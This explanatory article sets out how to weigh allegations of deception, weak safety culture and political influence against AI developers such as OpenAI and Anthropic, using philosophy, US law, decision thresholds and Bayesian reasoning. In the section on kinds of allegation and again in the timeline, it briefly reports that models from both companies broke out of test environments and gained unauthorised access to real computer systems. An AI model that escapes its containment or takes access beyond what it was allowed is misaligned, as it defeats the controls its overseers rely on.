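# Allegations of deception and weak safety culture at AI developers: what the evidence shows and how to weigh it

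## What has been alleged about AI developers?

AI developers are the companies that train frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. Since November 2023, former directors, employees, rival executives and watchdog groups have accused several of these companies of misleading people, putting speed or profit ahead of safety, and trading favours with politicians or giving way to them. The companies have denied some of the accusations, responded to others by promising to improve, and left many unanswered.

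The allegations most often concern five developers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a non-profit in 2015 and restructured in 2019 to raise capital, according to its announcement that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was leaving (OpenAI, 2023). Since October 2025 its non-profit foundation has controlled a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) objects that only two of the foundation's eleven directors sit outside the company's board. A group that had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, in 2021. Anthropic has long presented itself as the more safety-minded of the leading companies, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has released many of its models for anyone to download.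 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok. It merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX early in 2026 and was renamed SpaceXAI that July, though most people still know it by the older name (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026).

Outsiders know AI developers largely through what the companies choose to publish. Their own staff run most of the safety tests, and they publish no minutes of the meetings where they decide whether a model is ready. Outsiders often can't use the model itself either. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything the public can use.

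Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, tried to measure how much developers disclose. They scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale and found an average of about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta all landed in a middle group that averaged 36, and xAI scored 14. Some of the fall may come from the yardstick, since the researchers rewrote many of the indicators between editions, but some companies did stop publishing things they had published before. Safety testing is a particular weak spot. Developers tend to release results, but seldom enough about their methods for anyone else to repeat the test, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. (A model that has already seen the questions can score better than it deserves.)

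Outside assessments also rely on what the companies say about themselves. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, graded nine companies in its AI Safety Index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the seven reviewers worked largely from public policies and company disclosures, plus a survey that four of the nine companies, including xAI, did not return.

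### Three kinds of allegation

Allegations of deception concern what someone came to believe and how. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, it said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Altman has since testified, in a lawsuit brought by Musk, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

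A charge of neglecting safety concerns what a company did, or failed to do, about a danger. Jan Leike led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He resigned in May 2024 and accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, made a similar complaint when he left in October 2026. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

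AI developers also face allegations of openness to political influence. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. Critics see such money as a way to buy favourable rules. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that what the company sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policy positions.

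Proof of one kind of misconduct doesn't show whether a developer is guilty of the others. A developer that accurately announces it has cut its testing time from months to days is honest but may well be careless, while one that tests for months and refuses to discuss the results is careful but evasive. A company that tests well and reports truthfully can still spend heavily to get the laws it wants. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The escapes are evidence against the companies' care, but the disclosures, if they were accurate and complete, are evidence of their candour.

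The published scores also diverge. Anthropic ranked first in the AI Safety Index, with a C+, but it sent Wan and colleagues no transparency report, so they had to collect its information themselves. They gave IBM 95 out of 100, the highest score in the history of their index. That score measures how much IBM discloses, not how well it tests its models.

### Deception and its neighbours

A speaker deceives people when they cause them to believe something that the speaker knows is false or whose truth the speaker does not care about. The speaker can do this by making a statement or by leaving something out.

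Lying is narrower than deception, which doesn't require a false statement. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it to be false, and intends the other person to believe it. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary truthfully answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but doesn't mention that she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this paltering. A developer would palter if it announced that outside experts had tested a model but deliberately did not disclose that it gave them only a single afternoon.

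Deception also requires that someone come to hold a false belief, whereas a lie doesn't have to be believed to be a lie. So anyone who alleges deception, rather than attempted deception, should be able to say who came to believe what.

The words about not caring deliberately extend the traditional definition, which covers only speakers who know or believe that what they say is false. The philosopher Thomas Carson also counts cases such as that of a man who has no idea whether a bridge is safe, persuades a woman that it is, and turns out to be wrong. Similarly, American securities law requires a state of mind called scienter for a false statement to be fraudulent, and courts generally count recklessness as scienter. The extension matters for companies because an executive who assures reporters that a model passed its safety review, without having checked, has not knowingly said anything false.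 Deception by a company is also harder to show because the person who speaks for it is often not the person who knows the facts. A spokesperson may repeat in good faith something that an engineer at the company knows is wrong, and the accuser then has to show who knew and whether that person let the statement stand.

Several other things look like deception from outside:

- **Honest error.** The speaker believed the false statement. Some philosophers would still call the result deception, but many hold that deception must be intentional and use "mislead" for the accidental cases.
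- **A changed mind.** Reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. The change alone does not show that anyone was insincere when making the commitment.
- **A broken promise.** In mid-2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a team working on extreme risks from AI. The New Yorker later reported that the team got around 1–2%, according to Tech Brew. If that is right, OpenAI broke the promise. It deceived people only if it never meant to keep the promise, or misled them about the shortfall.
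- **Vague sales talk.** "Responsible" is too loose a word to be false in any way that an outsider could check. Anthropic's statement that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension" is firmer, because one can look for a case of tension and see which side won.

Silence is the hardest case. Some philosophers count it as deception to keep a person from learning a truth, while others reply that a person who is merely uninformed has not acquired a false belief. The second view seems better for judging companies. A developer that publishes nothing about its training data leaves the public ignorant, but an omission can deceive if it gives the public a false picture, as when a developer publishes the tests its model passed and leaves out the ones it failed.

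### Safety culture

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. An advisory group to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in 1986, in a report on the meeting that reviewed the Chernobyl accident. The term spread before people agreed on its meaning, so the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). By that definition, an organisation has a safety culture when its characteristics and its people's attitudes ensure that, as an overriding priority, safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

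The group divided this into a framework, which managers must build, and the response of staff at every level. The framework includes clear responsibility for safety, enough experienced people to work without rushing, and (in large organisations) an internal unit that monitors safety and reports to senior management. Safety must take priority when it conflicts with production or the project schedule. The group thought good procedures were not enough if people followed them mechanically. It expected every organisation to respond, "But this is what we do already", so it asked for tangible signs and drew up questions organisations could use to examine themselves.

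An AI developer's safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how much weight safety gets when it conflicts with speed or profit. A company can have a poor one even if no one there lies or wishes harm. Accidents are an uncertain guide because even a careful company can have one, and a careless company can avoid them for years by luck. The comparison with nuclear power is also limited, because the IAEA's group assumed that a legislature and a regulator with real powers would oversee the operator, whereas AI developers wrote most of their early safety rules themselves, as voluntary commitments.

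### Influence in both directions

Companies try to influence governments through donations, lobbying and public support for particular bills. Curi's sources describe firms that now see some regulation as inevitable and work to shape the rules in their favour instead of simply resisting them. When an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, the result is usually called regulatory capture.

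Governments also influence AI companies, because they are large customers and can help or hinder a company's business. Anthropic clashed with senior officials of the Trump administration in 2026, and its own researchers then complicated its attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. A company can let politics affect safety by buying a favourable law or by dropping a safeguard under official pressure. Allegations of "political influence" often don't specify whether the company took the initiative or gave in to pressure.

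### From November 2023 to November 2026

- **17 November 2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns after a chaotic week and a staff revolt, as Nolan (2025), in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, recounted.
- **May 2024:** Leike resigns and OpenAI's "superalignment" team dissolves, according to a timeline by Gizmodo.
- **2024:** Musk files the current lawsuit, which accuses OpenAI and Altman of betraying the non-profit mission.
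- **June 2025:** Two watchdog groups publish "The OpenAI Files", much of it a compilation of earlier press reports.
- **October 2025:** OpenAI restructures under an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.
- **February 2026:** At least four senior people leave OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week, by the count in Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026).
- **Spring 2026:** Altman testifies at the trial of Musk's lawsuit and rejects its central claim.
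- **Summer 2026:** OpenAI and Anthropic disclose the escapes from their test environments.
- **8 September 2026:** Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announces his resignation from Anthropic and accuses it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".
- **29 September 2026:** OpenAI and other developers sign a voluntary safety accord with President Trump.
- **1 October 2026:** OpenAI confirms that it has fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.
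- **November 2026:** Anthropic sells shares to the public and raises $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).
- **24 November 2026:** Mills reports that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that the newest internal models can be released safely, while both companies answer that safety may slow them down.

### Two questions to ask

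What exactly does the accuser claim? And what would we expect to see if the claim were false?

Gizmodo's timeline of safety leaders leaving OpenAI runs from May 2024 to July 2026. The departures are a fact, but saying these people left because the company neglects safety is a claim about both their reasons and the company. A neglectful company would probably lose such people, but a careful one might too, given that pay for the most sought-after researchers has reached hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Curi.

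## How strong must the evidence be?

Evidence such as a series of resignations rarely makes an allegation certain, so anyone who plans to act on it must decide how much certainty is enough. Courts decide this in advance by setting a standard of proof, which is how probable a claim must be before the court will act on it.

### Standards of proof in court

American courts mainly use three standards of proof. In an ordinary civil dispute over money, the person suing must prove the claim by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it is more likely true than false. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence", in some civil cases where the defendant stands to lose more than money.

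The U.S. Supreme Court explained the purpose of standards of proof in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about committing a man to a mental hospital indefinitely. Courts make mistakes, and the standard determines who bears the risk of them. Two companies arguing over a debt share the risk about equally, because society has little stake in which of them wrongly loses. In a criminal trial, society takes nearly all the risk and accepts that some guilty people will go free. The Court chose the middle standard for hospital commitment. It noted that some jurisdictions also use that standard for civil fraud, because a mistaken finding can wrongly tarnish the defendant's reputation. A public charge that an executive deceived the board carries much the same risk.

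The choice of a standard of proof can decide a case. A New York judge found that a 12-year-old boy had stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The judge agreed with the boy's lawyer that the theft hadn't been proved beyond a reasonable doubt, but said state law required only a preponderance of the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the result in *In re Winship* (1970). Justice John Harlan, who sided with the majority, added that the choice of standard should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

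Judges usually avoid putting numbers on these phrases, but some legal theorists do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives rough equivalents of more than 50% for a preponderance, 75–80% for clear and convincing evidence, and 95% for proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Other theorists reply that no probability, however high, is enough. Suppose a survey found that nine in ten companies in an industry exaggerate their safety testing. Any one of them is then 90% likely to be exaggerating, yet fining a company on the survey alone would be unfair, because none of the evidence is about that company in particular. This objection is strong when the question is whether to punish someone, but much weaker for a job applicant, who can reasonably avoid the whole industry because of the survey.

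### Deception, fraud and defamation in American law

A court also needs to know what the accuser must prove. Lawyers call these separate points the elements of a claim, and the elements of dishonesty vary a good deal between branches of law.

The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, set out its test for deception in a letter to Congress. The FTC (1983) looks for:

- a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead;
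- a consumer who would be acting reasonably in taking it the misleading way;
- materiality, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

A company that sincerely believes its own false advertisement can still break the law, because the FTC doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. It also doesn't have to find anyone who believed the claim. Deception in this legal sense is therefore broader than in the ordinary sense, and an FTC finding against a developer wouldn't by itself show that anyone there was dishonest.

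Materiality is rarely an obstacle in safety cases, because the FTC treats claims that significantly involve health or safety as material. It is usually harder to show that the company claimed anything definite. The FTC generally ignores puffery, meaning boasts that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. But it rejected that defense from a company that called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase appeared among other grossly exaggerated claims and made them more believable. An omission is deceptive only if it leaves consumers with a false impression; it isn't enough that they would have liked to know more. The FTC also considers the audience, so it would judge a chatbot advertisement aimed at children by how a reasonable child would understand it, and a technical notice to doctors by what doctors know.

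The test covers only consumers, so it does not apply to the complaint by OpenAI's directors about Sam Altman's candour.

Securities fraud is harder to prove. FindLaw's *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices* reproduces almost all of Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against it. The rule prohibits untrue statements of material fact and half-truths, which mislead because the speaker left out a material fact. The statement must be connected with the purchase or sale of a security, such as a share. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that an investor who sues must also prove scienter, which means knowledge or, in most lower courts, recklessness. The investor must also show that they relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result.

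Suppose a developer advertises that independent experts tested its chatbot. The marketing staff believed this in good faith, but the tests never took place. The FTC could act on the advertisement. An investor who bought shares because of it would probably lose in court, unless someone responsible for the statement knew the truth or recklessly failed to check.

*New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) established that a public official who sues for defamation over criticism of official conduct must prove "actual malice", and the Supreme Court extended the rule to other public figures three years later. Actual malice means that the accuser knew the accusation was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The person suing must prove this by clear and convincing evidence. A famous chief executive would almost certainly count as a public figure, so critics who make an honest mistake about one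 are fairly safe. If a company loses such a case, or never brings one, that is therefore only weak evidence that the accusation was true.

Defamation law also makes vague accusations safer to publish than specific ones, because a court generally can't hold a critic liable for a statement that nobody could prove false. For example, "untrustworthy" is safer than "told the board on 3 May that the model had passed a test it had failed", though the second is far more useful to a reader.

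### When is it worth acting?

Most people who hear an allegation against an AI developer aren't judges, and their mistakes have different costs. A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability that the allegation is true. If it is true, acting on it leaves the decision-maker better off, by an amount B, than doing nothing would. If it is false, acting leaves them worse off by an amount C. On average, then, acting gains

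pB − (1 − p)C

This is greater than zero when pB > C − pC. Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, so acting is worthwhile when

**p > C / (B + C)**

Only the ratio between B and C matters. If they are equal, the threshold is 50%, the ordinary civil standard. Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines B as the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and C as the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) applies the same reasoning to criminal trials. If wrongly convicting someone of murder is ten times as bad as wrongly acquitting them, the court should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

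The figures in this table are invented, but they show how far apart reasonable thresholds can be.

| Who decides | Action | B | C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicant with a similar offer elsewhere | Turn the developer down | 6 months' pay | 2 months' pay | 25% |
| Job applicant with no other offer | Turn the developer down | 6 months' pay | 12 months' pay | 67% |
| Regulator | Open an inquiry | $45 million | $5 million | 10% |
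| Civil court | Impose a penalty for fraud | 1 unit | 3 units | 75% |
| Criminal court | Convict | 1 unit | 10 units | 91% |

Both applicants think joining a deceitful company would be as bad for them as losing six months' pay. The first would give up little by going elsewhere, while the second would face a long search for work. The regulator's $5 million covers its own staff and the company's lawyers, and the $45 million is the harm it expects to prevent by catching a real deception early.

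If everyone in the table puts the probability at 30%, they agree about the evidence but should still act differently. The regulator should open its inquiry, and neither court should punish the developer. The first applicant should take the other job, while the second should join the developer. "Innocent until proven guilty" is a good rule for the criminal court but a poor one for someone choosing between two similar jobs. Opening an inquiry also reveals little about guilt, since a regulator with a 10% threshold will properly investigate many companies that have done nothing wrong.

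Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the formula assumes the probabilities and the outcomes are independent, and that mixing them counts the same thing twice. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone has a reason to set B very high, and so to act on thinner evidence of deception, but that fear is not a reason to think the deception more probable. The medical model also assumes that no further test is available. An applicant who could learn a lot from two phone calls to former employees should make the calls before applying any threshold.

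Courts don't adjust their standards this freely. Ross observes in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that the International Criminal Court judges war crimes by the same standard that a local court applies to petty theft. Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar, argues in *Burden of Proof* that doctors should weigh what a treatment would do in each case, and that it would be absurd for them to follow a fixed slogan about how many healthy patients may suffer side effects to save one sick one. But courts, unlike patients or job applicants, have a reason to keep their standards fixed. People need to know in advance how the state will treat them, and to see that it treats others the same way.

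### How precise must an accusation be?

This only works if p is the probability of a definite claim. In November 2025 Mikhail Samin, who campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a post titled "Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy". It collected allegations about the company's lobbying, its governance and its changes to earlier safety commitments. Much of the discussion that followed was about whether it was fair to call any company "untrustworthy".

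Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, agreed that the post contained evidence of "shady" conduct and that someone should collect it in one place. But he called the headline an "extremely low-resolution claim" because it was unclear whether it meant untrustworthy compared with other AI developers, companies in general, or people in general. He argued that good criticism names a standard of behaviour and shows where someone fell short of it. He also thought the post made it hard to separate Samin's evidence from his inferences, and that Samin hadn't properly considered whether Anthropic's leaders had simply changed their minds.

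Samin asked for particular examples, and Ngo eventually listed six. In one, Samin asserted that an Anthropic executive "would have known" that a public statement about a bill was wrong. Samin had the statement and the terms of the bill, but neither shows what the executive knew. The inference may well be reasonable, since people whose job includes commenting on bills usually read them, but it is still an inference about knowledge, which is what separates deception from a mistake. Another was the claim that Anthropic had become "basically just as focused" on commercial products as OpenAI. Ngo asked whether this referred to headcount, computing power, executives' time or something else, because the answer could differ for each.

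One reader replied that all this missed the point, because Anthropic had made explicit statements and then violated them, and nobody needs to know a company's intentions to decide whether to rely on its next promise. Samin argued that a system can have many parts and still be untrustworthy as a whole, and that a blunt description of it can be accurate. In his post, he also responded to the suggestion that Anthropic's leaders had changed their minds. He wrote that if they were only learning as they went, their views should have moved in various directions, but their views kept moving towards less restraint.

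The reply about broken promises works if "untrustworthy" means "likely to drop a commitment when keeping it becomes hard", because past behaviour is then the right evidence and intent hardly matters. But Samin's post also accused Anthropic's leaders of being deceptive, and a list of broken promises can't establish that without some evidence of what they knew or meant at the time. The argument from direction has a similar gap. A steady drift towards less restraint does suggest a cause other than new information, but competition could produce the same drift in people who sincerely believe every new position they adopt.

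Samin is right that a verdict on a whole company can be true, but readers can't use it without a comparison. He writes in his post that the other leading AI companies are even worse. His evidence may therefore favour Anthropic for someone choosing between it and a rival, but it counts against Anthropic for someone choosing between AI and another career.

People can also correct specific claims one by one, which they can't do with a general charge such as "untrustworthy". The post originally quoted an Anthropic employee on the company's plans to stay just behind the leaders in AI. A reader pointed out that the words were another person's recollection of a private conversation, and Samin removed the quotation and apologised. When the post made three connected claims about Anthropic's conduct over a California safety bill, a commenter who defended the company called them "complicated, false,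 and false" and explained the first.

Ngo disclosed that about two-thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares, and that he was friends with the founders of a biotechnology company and with another person whom Samin had criticised earlier. The shares gave him no obvious reason to protect Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, although anyone with money in AI might prefer a gentler public debate about it. The friendships are a better reason to be cautious about his low opinion of Samin's work in general. They don't much affect his point about evidence and inference, because anyone can check that against the post.

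Ngo also worried that holding critics to a high standard makes criticism harder, and he thought people had been too ready to trust AI companies in the past. But he believed outsiders underestimate how many things a company's leaders must handle at once, and how easily even fairly trustworthy people get some of them wrong. He said he didn't know how to balance the two concerns. Samin applied the same standard to Ngo's own comment, and Ngo accepted that it fell short in places. He argued that stronger and more prominent claims need more care, and that his own headline claim had only been "I feel confused". His argument fits the threshold formula, since a false accusation does more damage when it is severe and widely read.

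Some demands on critics are much easier to meet than others, and separating them resolves part of the conflict. Proving what an executive knew may take internal documents that only a court can obtain, and if critics had to wait for those, companies that keep secrets well would escape criticism. But a critic can easily quote the executive's statement with its date, quote the bill, and label the claim that he knew as an inference.

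## How should separate pieces of evidence be weighed together?

To use a threshold, a person needs a probability to compare with it. Most pieces of evidence about AI developers, such as a leaked memo, a former employee's account or a company's denial, leave room for doubt. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how to combine them into a single probability.

### Bayes' rule

The rule is simplest in odds. If an allegation has odds of 1 to 4, it is true in one such case out of five, so its probability is 20%. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds:

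**new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence arrives. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the allegation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the allegation is false. Even dramatic evidence leaves the odds unchanged if its ratio is 1.

Suppose the prior odds that an executive misled the board about a safety test are 1 to 4. A former employee then says it happened. If an employee would say this 30% of the time when the charge is true and 10% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds rise to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. If two more witnesses say the same from their own knowledge, and each statement also has a ratio of 3, the odds rise to 9 to 4 and then to 27 to 4, a probability of 87%.

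But suppose the other two witnesses only heard the story from the first. They would repeat it whether or not it was true, so each has a ratio of 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 4, or about 43%. By the invented thresholds in the earlier table, a civil court should impose a penalty for fraud at 87% but not at 43%.

Real witnesses are often only partly independent. Three people who sat through the same confusing meeting may share a misunderstanding, and three who have since talked it over may have adjusted their memories to match. The second witness's ratio should therefore measure how much more probable that account is if the charge is true than if it is false, given what the first witness has already said. If the ratios are 3, 2 and 1.5, starting odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4, or a probability of 69%.

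People are bad at correcting for shared sources. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports four experiments in which participants were as confident in a conclusion when its supporters all relied on one primary source as when they relied on several independent ones. Governments make the same mistake, with much worse consequences. Significant evidence behind the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 came from the fabricated claims of a single informant, code-named Curveball.

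A denial changes the odds very little, because almost every accused company issues one. Suppose a company would deny the charge 95% of the time if it were true and 99% of the time if it were false. The ratio of the two is 0.96, which lowers the 87% in the example by about half a percentage point. Silence is also weak evidence, because plenty of companies decline to comment on everything. A denial counts for more if it includes something a guilty company would struggle to produce, such as the minutes of the meeting. An admission counts for a great deal, because innocent companies rarely make one. Lawyers call it a statement against interest, meaning one that harms whoever makes it.

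### How common is corporate fraud?

The usual starting point for the prior odds is the base rate, which is how common this kind of misconduct is among comparable companies. The base rate of fraud is hard to measure because some frauds are never discovered.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, got around this with a natural experiment. Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies until it was destroyed by the accounting scandal at one client, the energy company Enron. Its other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) searched those companies for similar fraud. The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003.

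This comparison gives an estimate of the share of fraud that normally comes to light, assuming that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies and that the extra scrutiny exposed all their fraud. The estimate is the rate of exposure among the other companies divided by the rate among Andersen's former clients. For example, if 3% of the other companies and 9% of the former clients were caught, normal scrutiny would catch a third of frauds.

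The actual estimates ranged from 29% to 52%, depending on the measure of misconduct, and the researchers' best estimate was 33%. In an average year from 1998 to 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 gives an estimate that about 10% of large companies committed securities fraud each year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%.

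The evidence mostly supports the first assumption. On eight measures, Dyck and colleagues found no significant sign that Andersen's clients had been worse than other companies before the scandal, and the two groups looked alike again from 2004 to 2006. The second assumption is probably too strong, but any fraud that the scrutiny missed would push the true rate above 10%. The estimate has also changed over time. A draft by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014), also titled *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, estimated that one company in seven committed fraud and that a quarter of fraud was detected. A University of Toronto article, *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, puts earlier estimates of the rate at 10–18%.

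"Fraud" here means alleged fraud. The companies settled these cases out of court, so nobody proved intent. The number is much higher under a looser definition. The researchers estimate that 41% of large companies misrepresent their financial reports in an average year, excluding simple clerical errors.

Private AI developers resemble this sample only partly. The study covers listed companies with more than $750 million in assets, while most of the allegations against OpenAI and Anthropic date from years when both were private. When a listed company's share price drops sharply, specialist lawyers sue and comb its reports for false statements. A private company has no public share price to trigger this, so its frauds are probably more likely to stay hidden, though that doesn't mean it commits more of them. The study cites research finding that companies start more frauds in booms, when monitoring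 is weaker and cheating pays managers better, which is a reason to use a figure above 10% for AI. The biggest difference is that the study measures securities fraud, which means misleading investors, and nobody has a comparable figure for misleading a board or the public about safety.

The prior also depends on the time span. If 10% of companies commit fraud in any one year, the share that do so at some point in three years lies between 10% (the same companies every year) and 30% (different companies each year). The prior of 1 to 4 in the example falls inside that range. But it covers any fraud, so a specific charge about one statement to one board should start with a lower prior and needs specific evidence to raise it.

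### Which sources deserve the most weight?

The following ranking runs from strongest to weakest, when everything else is equal.

| Kind of source | Why it carries weight | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Contemporaneous document, such as an email or minutes | The writer made it before any dispute gave a reason to shape it | Forgery, missing context, selective release |
| Sworn testimony | Lying is a crime, and the other side can cross-examine | Bad memory, careful evasion |
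| Company's filing with a regulator | False statements can bring penalties | Vague wording, omissions |
| Named first-hand witness | The witness's reputation is at stake, and others can reply | Interests, a narrow view of events |
| Anonymous first-hand witness | A good reporter knows who it is and has checked the account | Readers can't judge motives, or tell whether two articles quote the same person |
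| Complaint in a lawsuit | Lawyers need some basis for what they file | One side wrote it to win |
| Compilation | It leads readers to the originals | Selection, double counting |
| Repost | It adds nothing to the original | Copying errors, a missing original |

The order is only a rough guide. A genuine email that barely relates to the allegation is weaker evidence than testimony from a named witness who was present. Internal emails attached to a complaint belong in the top row, even though the complaint itself doesn't.

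Intelligence services grade the source and the information separately. The British Admiralty developed the system during the Second World War, and NATO adopted it. In the 2003 version that Dragos reproduces in *STANAG 2511*, a letter rates the source on its record, from A ("completely reliable") to E ("unreliable"), with F for a source that has no record to judge. A number rates the information from 1 ("confirmed by other sources") to 5 ("improbable"), with 6 for information whose truth can't be judged. A report from a usually reliable source gets B2 if it is probably true and B6 if nobody can assess its truth.

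Grading the source and the report separately keeps evaluators from judging a report solely by its source's reputation. An evaluator can give a report a 1 only when it is certain that the report comes from a different source than the information already on file, so ten articles that quote the same memo don't confirm each other.

In practice, evaluators tend not to keep the two grades separate. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility*, review older research in which evaluators mostly gave matching grades, such as A1 or C3, although their instructions were to judge each scale independently. They also describe a 1975 study in which US Army captains interpreted the grades in two different tasks and gave inconsistent or ambiguous answers in about a third of cases.

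The NATO scale has another weakness for judging companies. Unconfirmed information can get a 3 ("possibly true") if it doesn't conflict with the target's previously reported behaviour. So a new accusation against a company with a bad reputation gets a better grade than the same accusation against an admired one, even if the bad reputation rests on earlier unconfirmed accusations.

### The OpenAI Files

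"The OpenAI Files", the watchdog groups' June 2025 report, shows the uses and limits of a compilation. The groups called it the "most comprehensive collection to date" of documented concerns about OpenAI's governance, leadership and culture. Nolan reports that it draws on legal complaints, social media posts, open letters and press reports. OpenAI did not respond to her request for comment.

*The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (The Tech Oversight Project, 2025), one group's announcement of the report, counts over 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. These sources aren't independent. Several articles may go back to one resignation, and several people may be describing one meeting. Treating the sources as independent could greatly overstate the evidence. Suppose each source were only 1.1 times as probable if the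 charges are true as if they are false. Two hundred independent sources would then multiply the odds that the charges are true by about 190 million.

For instance, Nolan's article on the Files repeats a report that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told staff she was not comfortable with Sam Altman leading the company to human-level AI. Nolan took this from an article by Karen Hao in The Atlantic, so the two articles count as only one report of what Murati said.

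A compilation is useful because it puts dated statements side by side. A reader can then check a promise against later conduct, or notice that people who left in different years, apparently without consulting each other, describe the same problem. It can also draw attention to an old lawsuit or letter that few people had read.

The main bias to correct for is the compilers' selection of evidence. They set out to document concerns, so we can't tell from the lack of favourable evidence in their report whether any exists. If equally determined critics could fill as many pages about any large developer, the report's length is little evidence about OpenAI in particular. Specific items, such as the terms of an exit agreement, still count in full.

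### The 73% figure

A widely reposted claim is that AI companies overrode 73% of their safety evaluations. Daily AI Bites' *Safety Collapse*, a web article from April 2026, attributes the figure to an investigation by an outlet called The Editorial. That investigation supposedly drew on internal documents and interviews with more than two dozen current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The article gives no link, and two searches did not find the original report.

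The article's wording also shifts. It first says, in effect, that the companies "overrode or modified" the evaluations, and then that nearly three in four safety reviews ended in deployment despite advice to delay. These are different claims, since modifying an evaluation could mean only correcting a typo. The article doesn't give the number of evaluations, each company's total or any reply from the companies.

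Other checkable parts of Daily AI Bites' article give reason to doubt its reliability. It gives the time from March 2024 to August 2026 as 17 months, but it is 29. Near the end, it includes a stock passage about the strengths and weaknesses of AI agents that is unrelated to the subject.

The figure would be rated F6 on the NATO scale, which means that neither the source's reliability nor the figure's accuracy can be judged. A page like this could easily exist whether or not the figure was right, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and a hundred reposts of it would have the same ratio. The figure could still be right, and an original source may yet turn up.

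### What if the accuser has something to gain?

Many people who accuse AI developers would benefit from being believed. Rivals want customers and staff, litigants such as Elon Musk want to win in court, campaigners want new laws or donations, and shareholders may want damages. When the Tech Oversight Project announced the Files, OpenAI was planning to restructure, and the group called for it to keep its limits on investors' profits. The group also quoted its director as saying that Altman had "repeatedly lied to board members", a far stronger charge than a lack of candour. Altman has testified that he is honest.

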